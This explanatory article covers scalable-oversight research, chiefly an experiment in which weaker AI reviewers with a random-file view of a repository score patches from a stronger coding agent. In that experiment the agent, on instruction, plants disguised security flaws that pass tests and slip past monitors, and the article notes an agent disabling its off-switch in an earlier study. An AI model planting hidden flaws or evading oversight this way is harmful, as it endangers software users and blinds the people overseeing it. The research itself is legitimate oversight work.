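# AI code reviewers with a limited view of the repository as a model of weak oversight

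## How experiments imitate an overseer weaker than the AI

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not reliably judge unaided. The supervisor, or overseer, may be a person or another AI system, and the agent is the AI system that does the work. Developers train and correct AI systems largely by judging their output. If an agent becomes better at the work than its overseers, their judgements become unreliable, and an agent trained on them may learn to produce work that only looks right.

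To test oversight methods before anyone depends on them, researchers have a deliberately weakened overseer check a more capable agent. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) used AI code reviewers that saw a proposed change to a software project but only a few of the project's files, chosen at random. It is an open question how far results from reviewers that lack information apply to overseers that lack ability, which is the case that worries researchers.

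### The case that no one can score

Suppose an agent submits a thousand pieces of work and an overseer approves nine hundred. To grade the overseer, we need to know which of the thousand were bad, and in the hardest case nobody knows. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) traces this difficulty to the definition of scalable oversight: the tasks that need it are the ones humans struggle to evaluate, so humans also struggle to verify that an oversight method worked.

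Much very difficult work does not have this problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which do not. A mathematical proof that a computer can check is crisp, however clever its author. Whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe is fuzzy, and people can make systematic errors when judging such questions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than humans, where people can still tell whether a method worked. The method may then stop working on stronger models without anyone noticing.

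### Sandwiching

Sandwiching addresses the lack of an answer key by testing oversight on tasks that experts can grade. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) takes the idea from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researchers pick a task on which an AI model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then use the oversight technique being tested to try to get reliable work out of the model, without asking the experts for help or consulting anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result. If it is poor, the researchers revise the technique and try again. They hope to find a technique that works the first time, without experts to check the result.

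Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version. Multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group answered 100 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other answered 100 questions from QuALITY, a reading test built on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

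| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Each group had only five people, and the researchers dropped one from each because that person, working alone, beat the model's best result. Sandwiching experiments need participants who are weaker than the model.

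The two tasks also weakened participants in different ways. QuALITY participants could understand the story but did not have time to read it. One found that the most reliable tactic was to ask the model for a quotation and check it against the text. MMLU participants facing questions in unfamiliar subjects had no text to check, so they cross-examined the model by restarting the conversation and watching for inconsistent answers.

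A good score in a sandwiching experiment does not prove that participants oversaw the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the MMLU data and found that assisted participants were significantly less likely to be right when they went beyond one turn of conversation. (Harder questions may have prompted the longer conversations, so this is suggestive at most.) They propose that part of the gain came from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers for certain, and the model is right 60% of the time on the rest. The person scores 30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%, which is 72%, without finding any flaw in the model's reasoning. This habit no longer beats the model alone once the model can answer every question the person can, which is when oversight is most needed.

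Human experts are only one possible source of correct answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses code and logic tasks that a program can check. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) handles questions too broad for any single expert by using experts who can only rule out an answer. If each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random, an AI system that errs 30% of the time will choose the ruled-out option 10% of the time, so multiplying by three gives its error rate. This method still requires someone who can recognise a wrong answer.

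### Repositories, patches and SWE-bench

Code suits sandwiching because a computer can do some of the grading. A repository is the full set of files that make up a software project, and code in one file routinely uses functions that another file defines. A programmer who wants to change the project submits a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove, and a reviewer decides whether to accept it. If the reviewer is a language model, everything it reads has to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues could not fit several QuALITY stories into one prompt. Context windows have since grown a great deal, so experimenters who show a reviewer only a few files often do so on purpose.

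*SWE-bench* (2023) turned this routine into a test for AI agents. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 popular Python projects, and each starts from an issue, a real report of something to fix or add. The agent receives the issue and the repository and has to edit the code. A program then runs tests on the edited repository, and the patch passes or fails (*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024). The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of the problems. Overman and Bayati used SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems.

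Scores have risen so far that the benchmark is becoming less useful. On SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version from 2024, the best result had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a replacement. One reason was that models had seen the problems and their solutions in training. The other was that some tests rejected working solutions. OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed and found such tests in at least 59.4% of them.

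Both faults affect oversight experiments. A reviewer model trained on these popular projects may have memorized a file that the experimenter withholds, so withholding it may not fully limit what the reviewer knows. The tests are also an unreliable measure of whether a patch works, and a worse measure of whether it is safe, since a patch can fix the reported bug, pass every test and still open a security hole. Experimenters who care about safety therefore tend to plant the flaws themselves, so they know where the flaws are.

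### Four ways to weaken an overseer

Experimenters usually weaken the overseer in one of four ways. In code review they would look like this:

1. A smaller model: a small model reviews a patch that a large model wrote, and both have the whole repository.
2. Hidden information: the reviewer sees the patch, but not the file defining the function that the patch uses.
3. Less time: the reviewer has five minutes for a patch of two thousand lines.
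4. Simulated mistakes: the experimenter tells the reviewer, falsely, that the project's database code is always safe to call.

The most direct way to imitate a weaker mind is to use a smaller model as the overseer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used three older or smaller language models in place of humans to judge arguments from Gemini Pro 1.5. Anthropic also uses a weak model in place of a human in its work on weak-to-strong training, where the weak model supervises a strong one. Kenton and colleagues also limited the judges' information by withholding the article on some reading tasks. The standard example of limiting the overseer's time is the five-minute limit on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

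To simulate an overseer's mistakes, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges a belief about a scientific topic, which was true for about half of the judges and false for the rest (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Before hearing any arguments, these judges answered about 52% of related questions correctly, compared with 79.6% for judges with no induced belief. This method gives the experimenter fine control over how wrong the overseer is, but it limits the overseer's errors to ones the experimenter thought of.

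An experiment can also handicap the overseer by giving only the AI a certain tool. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) gave some agents a calculator that the judge did not have. In code review, the equivalent would be to let the agent run the project's tests while the reviewer can only read the code.

### Capability gap and information gap

A capability gap exists when the agent can reason or work better than the overseer, given the same information about the case at hand. If the agent has seen material about the case that the overseer has not, such as a file or an article, there is an information gap. What either party learned beforehand counts as capability. Kenton and colleagues likewise list factual knowledge among the capabilities in which future AI systems will probably exceed people.

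A little arithmetic separates the two. Suppose the agent, with the whole repository before it, can tell a good patch from a bad one 95% of the time. The overseer manages 80% with the whole repository and 60% with only part of it. The overseer's shortfall is 35 percentage points:

(95 − 80) + (80 − 60) = 15 + 20

The 15 points come from the capability gap, because both parties had the same material. The 20 points come from the information gap, because the overseer stayed the same and only the material changed. Kenton and colleagues measured the effect of the information gap on their reading tasks by having the judge answer with and without the article. The split depends on the reviewer as well as the file, since a file that adds 20 points for one reviewer may add nothing for another who cannot follow it.

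An overseer's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it has less ability than the AI or less information. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines capability asymmetry in terms of unaided accuracy. Each party has a capability level, accuracy rises with that level, and the judge's level is below that of at least one of the two AI consultants advising it. This definition works if everyone has the same material, but an able judge also becomes less accurate when a page is taken away, even though its ability hasn't changed.

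For example, a patch might add a search box to an online shop and pass whatever a customer types to a function called find_orders, which is in a file the patch does not change. The patch is harmless if that function keeps the customer's text separate from the database command. But if the function pastes the text into the command, a customer can type a command of their own and read other people's orders.

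A strong reviewer that has not seen the file immediately understands the danger and can name the exact fact it lacks. But the patch looks the same whether or not the function is safe, so the reviewer can only guess or raise the same alarm in both cases. If it can see the file, it can tell whether the function is safe.

A weak reviewer who has seen the file containing the decisive line does not recognise that the line matters. More files will not help and may make the line harder to find. An explanation might help, but the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it, and if the agent supplied it, the reviewer is again judging the output of a more capable AI.

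People fail in both ways. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists partial observability, where the evaluator sees only some of what happened, as one limit on human oversight. It also reports a study in which people with unlimited time to check machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors.

A lack of ability is harder to separate from a lack of information when the reviewer chooses what to read. A weak reviewer with access to the whole repository may not realise that find_orders matters, and so never open the file. Under a time limit, ability also affects how much information the reviewer has, since a faster reader gets through more of the code. Overman and Bayati gave their random-file reviewers less information than the agent and also used a smaller model for them.

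Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between overseer and AI should ideally come from differences in several capabilities, not from hidden information alone. This matters in practice because, in their experiments, judges who lacked the article did better when they watched two AI systems debate than when they judged unaided, but results were mixed on tasks where nothing was hidden. Carro and colleagues chose their judges by general ability for much the same reason, and concede that no current set-up fully reproduces oversight of an AI by a weaker overseer.

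### Measuring detection

Detection is the ability to tell bad work from good. Suppose a reviewer gives each of ten patches a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Four of the patches are bad and score 9, 7, 6 and 3. The six good ones score 8, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1. The reviewer flags every patch that scores 6 or more.

Recall is the share of bad patches that the reviewer flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of good patches that it flags, here one of six, or 17%. Neither number means much alone, since a reviewer that flags every patch has perfect recall. Lowering the threshold for flagging to 3 catches all four bad patches but raises the false-positive rate to 50%.

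AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a reviewer's scores separate bad patches from good ones without requiring a choice of threshold for flagging a patch. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad patch scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, four bad and six good patches make 24 pairs of one bad and one good patch. If the bad patch scores higher in 19 pairs and lower in the other 5, the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79.

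Unlike these figures, the reviewer's usefulness depends on how rare bad patches are. If only 4 patches in 1,000 were bad, the same reviewer with its threshold at 6 would catch 3 of them and raise 166 false alarms.

It also matters whether the overseer is reacting to the work or to which agent did it. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI supervisors watched 87 runs by AI agents, of which 25 succeeded. Every failure came from three weaker agents, and 18 of the successes came from one stronger agent. A supervisor could therefore have scored well by recognising the agent and distrusting the weaker ones whatever they did. The false alarms suggest that supervisors did not do this, since they raised them in 8% of cases when a weaker agent was succeeding and in 18% when the stronger one was.

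## The random-file reviewer experiment on SWE-bench

In Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), an agent proposes several actions and a panel of weaker AI reviewers scores each one. CCO weighs how useful an action looks against how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default called the baseline action. After each decision, the operator reports whether the outcome was bad, and CCO becomes more or less cautious in response. The operator chooses in advance a target rate α, the long-run share of bad outcomes they are willing to accept.

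In the main experiment the actions were patches, some of them with security flaws that the agent had planted on instruction.

### Three patches for each issue

The experiment used all 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. The SWE-bench maintainers built this subset from issues whose original fix edits a single existing file in at most three places. Fixes in the full *SWE-bench* benchmark edit 1.7 files on average and as many as 31. The Lite issues therefore call for short patches, but whether a short patch is safe can still depend on code elsewhere in the repository.

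Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, wrote three patches for every issue. It had a different number of turns for each patch, and could use them to read files, search the repository, write a patch or run the project's tests.

| Patch | Turns | Planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 9 to 12 | With probability one half |
| Medium effort | 5 to 8 | Never |
| Low effort | 1 to 4 | Never |

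The researchers drew the exact number of turns at random within each range and divided it by 12 to get the patch's utility, so a 12-turn patch had a utility of 1 and a 3-turn patch had a utility of 0.25. Utility in this experiment therefore measured effort. The selection did not take into account whether the patch fixed the issue. The researchers used the test results only afterwards, to see how much useful work CCO had let through.

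To create the flaws, Overman and Bayati had a third model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each issue and the names of the files involved. The model then wrote an instruction to add a common kind of security weakness that suited the code and would look like an ordinary programming choice. Before submitting, the agent could run the tests to check that the flaw had not visibly broken anything.

The patch with the highest utility was therefore also the only one that could be dangerous. The low-effort patch was the baseline action. It was treated as safe because nobody had asked for a flaw in it. A patch written in one turn may well contain an accidental flaw, but the experiment would not count it.

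### Ten reviewers with four files each

Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model, reviewed each patch in separate calls. Each reviewer received the issue text, the whole patch and four Python files drawn at random from the repository. The draw excluded build artifacts, which are files that software tools generate, and files over 50 kilobytes.

The researchers asked the reviewer to flag anything suspicious, unnecessary or out of keeping with the project's style, and to give one score from 1 (dangerous) to 10 (clean). The prompt contained no hints about which flaws to look for. A reply without a readable score counted as a 5. The researchers also used a setting that makes a model's answers vary between calls, so two reviewers could disagree even if they had drawn the same files.

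Overman and Bayati explain that they sample files at random because an overseer generally cannot read an entire codebase. The average repository in *SWE-bench* has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Haiku 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the average repository would not fit even at one token per line. Four files are 0.13% of the total, and ten reviewers with no files in common would see 1.3% between them, so a reviewer will rarely draw the one file that shows whether a patch is safe.

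This explains why a reviewer cannot read everything, but not why it gets only four files or why they are chosen at random. Four 50-kilobyte files come to about 50,000 tokens at most, a quarter of Haiku 4.5's context window. Cost was not an obvious obstacle either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* gives a price of $1 per million input tokens, so filling the window for all 9,000 reviews in the design would have cost about $1,800. Choosing the files at random also handicaps the reviewer more than a reading limit alone would. A human reviewer with time for four files would start with the file that the patch edits and then open the ones it depends on, whereas the random-file reviewer sees the edited lines but may never see the rest of that file.

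The researchers describe their set-up as a model of both a capability gap and an information gap, but the capability gap looks small. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.6 scores 79.6% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and Haiku 4.5 scores 73.3% in Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku*. Different test conditions can change a score by almost as much as the gap between the two models. Sonnet 4.6 gets 75% in *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, a summary of its test results by the research group Epoch AI. These scores measure how well a model fixes bugs, and Haiku 4.5 may lag further behind at spotting flaws. Still, the reviewers were probably handicapped mostly by missing information and by having only one reply, while the agent had up to 12 turns and a set of tools.

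The agent is no longer near the frontier. At its release, Epoch AI ranked it 4th of 160 models on its general capability index, and now ranks it tied for 55th of 242.

### From scores to a penalty

CCO divides every score by 10 and compares the reviewers' scores for a patch with their scores for the baseline. If q₁ is the first reviewer's score for the patch and b₁ is its score for the baseline, the penalty is

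|q₁ − b₁| + |q₂ − b₂| + … + |q₁₀ − b₁₀|

The baseline's own penalty is always zero. CCO selects the patch with the highest value of

utility − λ × penalty

where λ (lambda) sets how much weight the penalty carries.

Suppose the low-, medium- and high-effort patches took 2, 6 and 12 turns, and all ten reviewers give them scores of 8, 7 and 5, respectively. The penalty is then 10 × 0.1 = 1 for the medium-effort patch and 10 × 0.3 = 3 for the high-effort patch. The choice of patch depends on λ as follows.

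| λ | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | CCO selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.00 | High effort |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Medium effort |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | −0.10 | −0.80 | Low effort |

The form of the penalty comes from Attainable Utility Preservation, a way to stop an agent from doing damage that its designers forgot to forbid. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its reward badly. The method gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one. Before acting, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after the action and how well it could after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences and subtracts a multiple of the total from its reward. Breaking a machine changes how well the agent could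 pursue every goal that involves the machine, so it incurs a large penalty.

The auxiliary goals do not have to be sensible. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated them at random and still got careful behaviour with as few as five. They argue that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others, so an action that protects many arbitrary goals usually protects the right one too.

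CCO uses the reviewers' scores where the original formula uses auxiliary goals, and it compares against the baseline patch instead of against doing nothing. Random goals work because they are correlated with the goal that matters, but there is no similar argument that reviewers who see random files will react to a flaw.

The absolute value also has a different meaning in code review. Turner and colleagues penalise increases in ability as well as decreases because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. When they penalised only decreases, the agent disabled its off-switch. In code review, an increase means that the reviewers thought a patch cleaner than the baseline, but CCO penalises it as much as an equal decrease. If ten reviewers give a hasty baseline a 6 and a careful patch a 9, the careful patch has a penalty of 3, the same as a patch they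 scored 3.

### Adjusting λ after each decision

In Attainable Utility Preservation the designer fixes λ in advance, and it is easy to get wrong. Turner and colleagues found that a small λ let damage through and that a λ above 1 stopped the agent from ever going to its goal. CCO changes λ as it goes along, with a rule from Conformal Decision Theory, a framework for making safe decisions from unreliable predictions. After each decision,

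new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

In the SWE-bench experiment, the loss was 1 if the selected patch contained a planted flaw and 0 otherwise. The step size η (eta) was 0.3, and λ could not fall below zero. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) write the rule with the opposite sign because their decisions become bolder as λ increases.

With a target rate of 5% (α = 0.05), a bad outcome raises λ by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. If λ starts at zero, that increase alone would move the choice in the example above from the high-effort patch to the medium-effort one. A safe outcome lowers λ by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so it takes 19 safe outcomes to offset one bad one. λ therefore ends where it started if one decision in 20 is bad, which is the 5% target. With a 1% target, it takes 99 safe outcomes to offset a bad one.

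If the failure rate exceeds one in 20, λ rises and CCO chooses the baseline more often. After a long stretch with few or no failures, λ falls and CCO chooses the high-effort patch more often. CCO's failure rate therefore tends to end up near the target rather than well below it.

The rule doesn't need good predictions to meet its target. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a stock trader that acted on forecasts slightly negatively correlated with the actual returns, which is worse than having no forecasts. The rule still held the trader's losses to the chosen limit of 25% a year, because it made the trader sit out more often after losing money. With informative forecasts, the trader met the same limit and earned good returns. CCO can likewise hit its target rate with reviewers who detect very little.

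The step size matters in practice. Lekeufack and colleagues used the rule to steer a simulated robot through a crowd of pedestrians. The robot crossed safely with the three largest step sizes they tried, but with the smallest, λ changed too slowly and the robot hit a pedestrian.

Overman and Bayati compared an adjustable λ (CCO) with a fixed one in a grid world where an agent had to cross ground without harming animals, whose numbers rose and fell with the seasons. They matched the two versions on rate of harm, at 22.9% of steps for CCO and 22.5% for the fixed λ. CCO earned more reward, 70 against 62, and its rate of harm varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points against 1.3.

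### The guarantee and its assumptions

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Each bad outcome adds η to λ, and each decision of either kind subtracts ηα. Ignoring for a moment the rule that λ cannot fall below zero, after T decisions

final λ = initial λ + η × (number of bad outcomes − αT)

Dividing by ηT and rearranging gives

share of bad outcomes = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

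The share of bad outcomes can stay well above the target only if λ keeps growing, and λ has a ceiling. At some value, written λ̄, the penalty outweighs any advantage in utility and CCO selects the baseline on every issue. The baseline is safe, so λ falls again. The furthest λ can overshoot λ̄ is one step of size η. Writing λ₀ for the initial value, this gives the finite-time bound:

share of bad outcomes ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

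The bound still holds with the floor at zero. The second term shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. The bound holds for any issues in any order, even if an adversary chooses them.

The second term can still be large after only 300 decisions. Overman and Bayati do not give λ̄ for SWE-bench, but the design limits it. A high-effort patch can exceed the baseline's utility by at most 11/12, and if reviewers give whole-number scores, the smallest penalty above zero is 0.1. So λ̄ could be as high as 9.2, and if λ starts at zero, the second term is then 10.5 percentage points. For a target of 5%, the theorem rules out only rates above about 15.5%. The experiment came much closer to its targets than the theorem guarantees.

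Early failures can also be consecutive. Suppose a flawed action scores higher than the baseline until λ reaches 3. With the step size and target above, CCO will choose the flawed action 11 times in a row before it switches. The researchers use a similar construction to prove that no analysis could improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

1. The baseline action is always safe.
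2. Every other candidate has a penalty above zero. If all the reviewers give a flawed patch the same scores as the baseline, no value of λ will reject it.
3. The operator observes the loss after each decision.

Experimenters who plant the flaws know the loss at once, but a company that installs a patch may take years to discover a security hole, or never find it. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of at most D decisions adds only D/T to the bound. They also prove that the effect of random errors in the observed losses shrinks as decisions accumulate, but the effect of systematic errors does not shrink. If the company's auditors find only half of the bad patches, CCO will hold the ones they find to 5% of decisions, and the true rate will settle near 10%.

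This is a serious limit for scalable oversight, where the hardest case is the one that no one can score. CCO still needs a reliable judge, but only after the decision. That helps with security flaws, which later audits and attacks can expose, but much less with fuzzy questions, which people may misjudge afterwards too.

Reviewer quality affects how much caution safety requires, so poor reviewers mainly reduce the useful work the operator gets. Overman and Bayati show that CCO rejects every harmful candidate once λ reaches B/κ, where B is the largest utility advantage over the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful candidate. If B is 0.9 and reviewers react strongly to every flaw, so that κ is 3, a λ of 0.3 is enough. If some flaws barely move their scores and κ is 0.3, λ has to reach 3. At that level, an honest patch with a modest penalty of 0.4 loses 1.2 points, more than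 its whole utility, so CCO chooses the baseline.

The researchers also say that CCO, because it controls a long-run rate, is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Results on the 300 issues

The results below show the share of issues on which CCO selected a patch with a planted flaw, and the share on which the selected patch passed the project's tests.

| Method | Flawed patch selected | Issue solved |
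|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, target 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| CCO, target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| CCO, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The realised rates are close to the targets, especially the strict ones. At the looser targets, CCO selected flawed patches less often than the target allowed, by 3 percentage points at 20% and 4 points at 25%. If λ started at zero, this is because the rule cannot lower λ below zero, so CCO gets no credit for a safe decision when λ is already there.

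All six CCO rows come from one set of patches and scores. The agent's patches did not depend on earlier selections, so the researchers could save every score and test result and replay the selections at any target. However, anything unusual about those patches would affect every row. For example, 55% of the high-effort patches had a flaw by chance, rather than the expected 50%.

The gain in useful work is modest. At the 5% target, CCO solved 43 issues, 7 more than the baseline alone, and selected 15 flawed patches. At the 25% target, it solved 23 more issues than the baseline and selected 63 flawed patches. A flawed patch can pass the tests, so some of the solved issues may have flawed patches. Solve rates are low throughout because the agent had at most 12 turns, whereas model developers typically allow 25 to 100 or more.

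### Other models, panels and baselines

Overman and Bayati repeated the experiment with OpenAI models, using GPT-5.4 as the agent and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the reviewer. They ran it three times for each combination of target and panel size, with panels of one to ten reviewers. CCO selected flawed patches at the following rates:

| Target | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
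|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 10.8% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 16.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 20.1% | 19.7% | 19.4% |

Even a single reviewer kept the rate within 2.2 points of the target, and larger panels mostly came closer. Much of the improvement is probably due to how the penalty is calculated. The penalty is a sum, so ten reviewers produce a larger penalty than one. A smaller λ is then enough to make the baseline win, and the second term in the bound shrinks. Multiplying one reviewer's penalty by ten would have a similar effect, so the closer tracking isn't good evidence that ten reviewers judge code better than one. Solve rates would be better evidence, but the researchers do not report them for this comparison.

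They also tried four ways of choosing the baseline, with a target of 10%:

| Baseline action | Flawed patch selected |
|---|---|
| The low-effort patch | 10.4% |
| The patch with the lowest penalty | 11.1% |
| The patch whose harshest reviewer is the least harsh | 9.8% |
| The patch with the highest average score | 10.7% |

Only the low-effort patch is certain to be free of planted flaws. The other rules can make a flawed patch the baseline, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Under the last rule, a flawed patch with the highest average score would have both zero penalty and the most utility, so CCO would select it for any λ. Since the rate was 10.7%, this happened on at most about one issue in nine.

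An earlier version of the experiment used no random files. Five Haiku 4.5 reviewers each judged patches on one fixed criterion, such as safety or simplicity, and the most useful of four candidate patches had a flaw with probability 0.3. Over five runs, CCO selected flawed patches on 6.3% of issues at the 5% target and on 19.5% at the 20% target. At the 5% target, it blocked 79% of the flaws, but to do so it fell back on the baseline 66% of the time. CCO tracked its targets about equally well with and without random files. The researchers did not vary the number of files in the main experiment, so its results cannot show how much the limited view impaired the reviewers' judgment.

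Overman and Bayati also tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games with labels for unethical actions, where five Haiku 4.5 overseers judged the choices of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent. With oversight and a target of 10%, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game and from 30.0% to 8.2% in another.

### When flaws become more common

The last comparison was with adaptive majority voting, a simpler way to use a panel. Each reviewer accepts a patch if its score is above a threshold. The method discards any patch that a majority rejects and selects the most useful one that remains. After every decision, it recalculates the threshold from all past results, aiming for the same target rate as CCO.

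When the probability of a planted flaw stayed constant, the two methods reached similar rates, but CCO settled in between a seventh and a half of the time. Overman and Bayati then raised that probability from 20% to 80% for the middle hundred issues and lowered it back to 20% for the last hundred.

| Target and method | Issues 1–100 | Issues 101–200 | Issues 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, CCO | 6.7% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
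| 5%, majority voting | 8.8% | 18.2% | 4.6% |
| 10%, CCO | 12.0% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| 10%, majority voting | 12.5% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| 15%, CCO | 14.4% | 15.1% | 14.4% |
| 15%, majority voting | 14.9% | 22.0% | 20.2% |

CCO stayed within about 2 points of its target throughout, while majority voting let through far more flawed patches in the middle stretch. This is an advantage for an operator whose agent might suddenly start to misbehave. But the two methods differ in how they respond to failures as well as in how they combine the scores. CCO's λ jumps after every failure, while the voting threshold depends on the whole history, so after a hundred issues with few flaws it adjusts slowly when flaws become common. Majority voting might have done just as well if its threshold had followed the same update rule as λ, but the researchers did not test this.

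## What the SWE-bench results say about the reviewers

CCO kept the rate of flawed patches close to its targets with one reviewer or ten, and with Anthropic's models or OpenAI's. This agreement between the realised rate and the target is called calibration, and it doesn't require detection, which is the reviewers' ability to tell flawed patches from clean ones. The published results are only weak evidence that these reviewers were good at detection.

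### Meeting the target with random scores

CCO gets information about flaws from the reviewers' scores before each decision and from the operator's report of the outcome afterwards. The operator's reports alone are enough to meet the target.

Suppose the ten reviewers ignored the patches and picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random. Two such scores differ by 3.3 points on average, so a typical patch would have a penalty of about 3.3 after CCO divides the scores by 10. The average high-effort patch takes 8 more turns than the average baseline, which gives it a utility advantage of 0.67. CCO therefore selects the baseline once λ is above roughly 0.67/3.3, or 0.2. With a 5% target, each flawed patch raises λ by 0.285, and CCO then selects the baseline on most of the next 20 issues while λ gradually falls. The long-run rate of flawed patches is one in 20, which matches the operator's target.

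The theorem also covers these reviewers. It requires every candidate's penalty to be above zero, and ten random scores would all match the baseline's only once in ten billion patches. The theorem does not establish how much useful work gets through. Lekeufack and colleagues, who devised the update rule, say that a version of their method that maximises utility, as CCO does, has no utility guarantee.

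Statisticians have met this problem with forecasts that give a range, such as a range for tomorrow's share price, which should cover the true value on a chosen percentage of days. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) describes a trivial predictor that ignores the data but meets a 95% target exactly, by giving an infinite range on 19 days out of 20 and an empty range on the other. The paper calls coverage alone "a meaningless metric" and also compares methods by how narrow their ranges are. One established method covered 95.6% of days for American Express shares, but its range was infinite on at least a tenth of them.

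The same gap between calibration and detection appears in email filtering. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) set three AI classifiers to flag phishing and spam while wrongly flagging at most 1% of legitimate emails. All three stayed below 1%, but a small model trained on such emails caught 99.5% of the phishing and spam, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 87.5%, and GPT-4o caught 56.4%. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) explains that detection depends on the information in the scores, while calibration only adds a guarantee around whatever scores it receives.

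### A coin flip in place of reviewers

A better test of the reviewers is to compare how many issues CCO and a method without reviewers solve at the same rate of flawed patches. Overman and Bayati do not make this comparison, but it is easy to calculate from their figures.

Always selecting the baseline solves 12.0% of issues with no flawed patches. Always selecting the high-effort patch solves 29.0%, with flawed patches on 55.0%. An operator could choose between the two with a weighted coin. If the coin picks the high-effort patch on one issue in 11, the expected results are

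flawed = 55.0 / 11 = 5.0%

solved = 12.0 + (29.0 − 12.0) / 11 = 13.5%

CCO solved 14.3% of the issues at the same rate of flawed patches. The reviewers therefore added about 0.8 percentage points, or two to three issues out of 300.

Perfect reviewers would have done much better, because they would let the operator take all the clean high-effort patches (45% of the total) and use the baseline elsewhere. If flawed and clean patches pass the tests equally often, this would solve 0.45 × 29.0 + 0.55 × 12.0 = 19.7% of issues without selecting any flawed patches. CCO also reached 19.7%, but only at the 25% target, where it selected 63 flawed patches.

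The first two columns below are the published results, and the other three are calculated from them. To make the comparison fair, the last column assumes that an operator with perfect reviewers knowingly accepts the same share of flawed patches as CCO does.

| Flawed patch selected | Solved by CCO | Solved by coin flip | Gain over coin flip (points) | Solved with perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
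| 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% | 0.6 | 19.9% |
| 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.8 | 20.5% |
| 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% | 0.3 | 21.3% |
| 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 0.3 | 22.0% |
| 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% | 0.4 | 22.5% |
| 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% | 1.2 | 23.2% |

(The gains use unrounded figures.)

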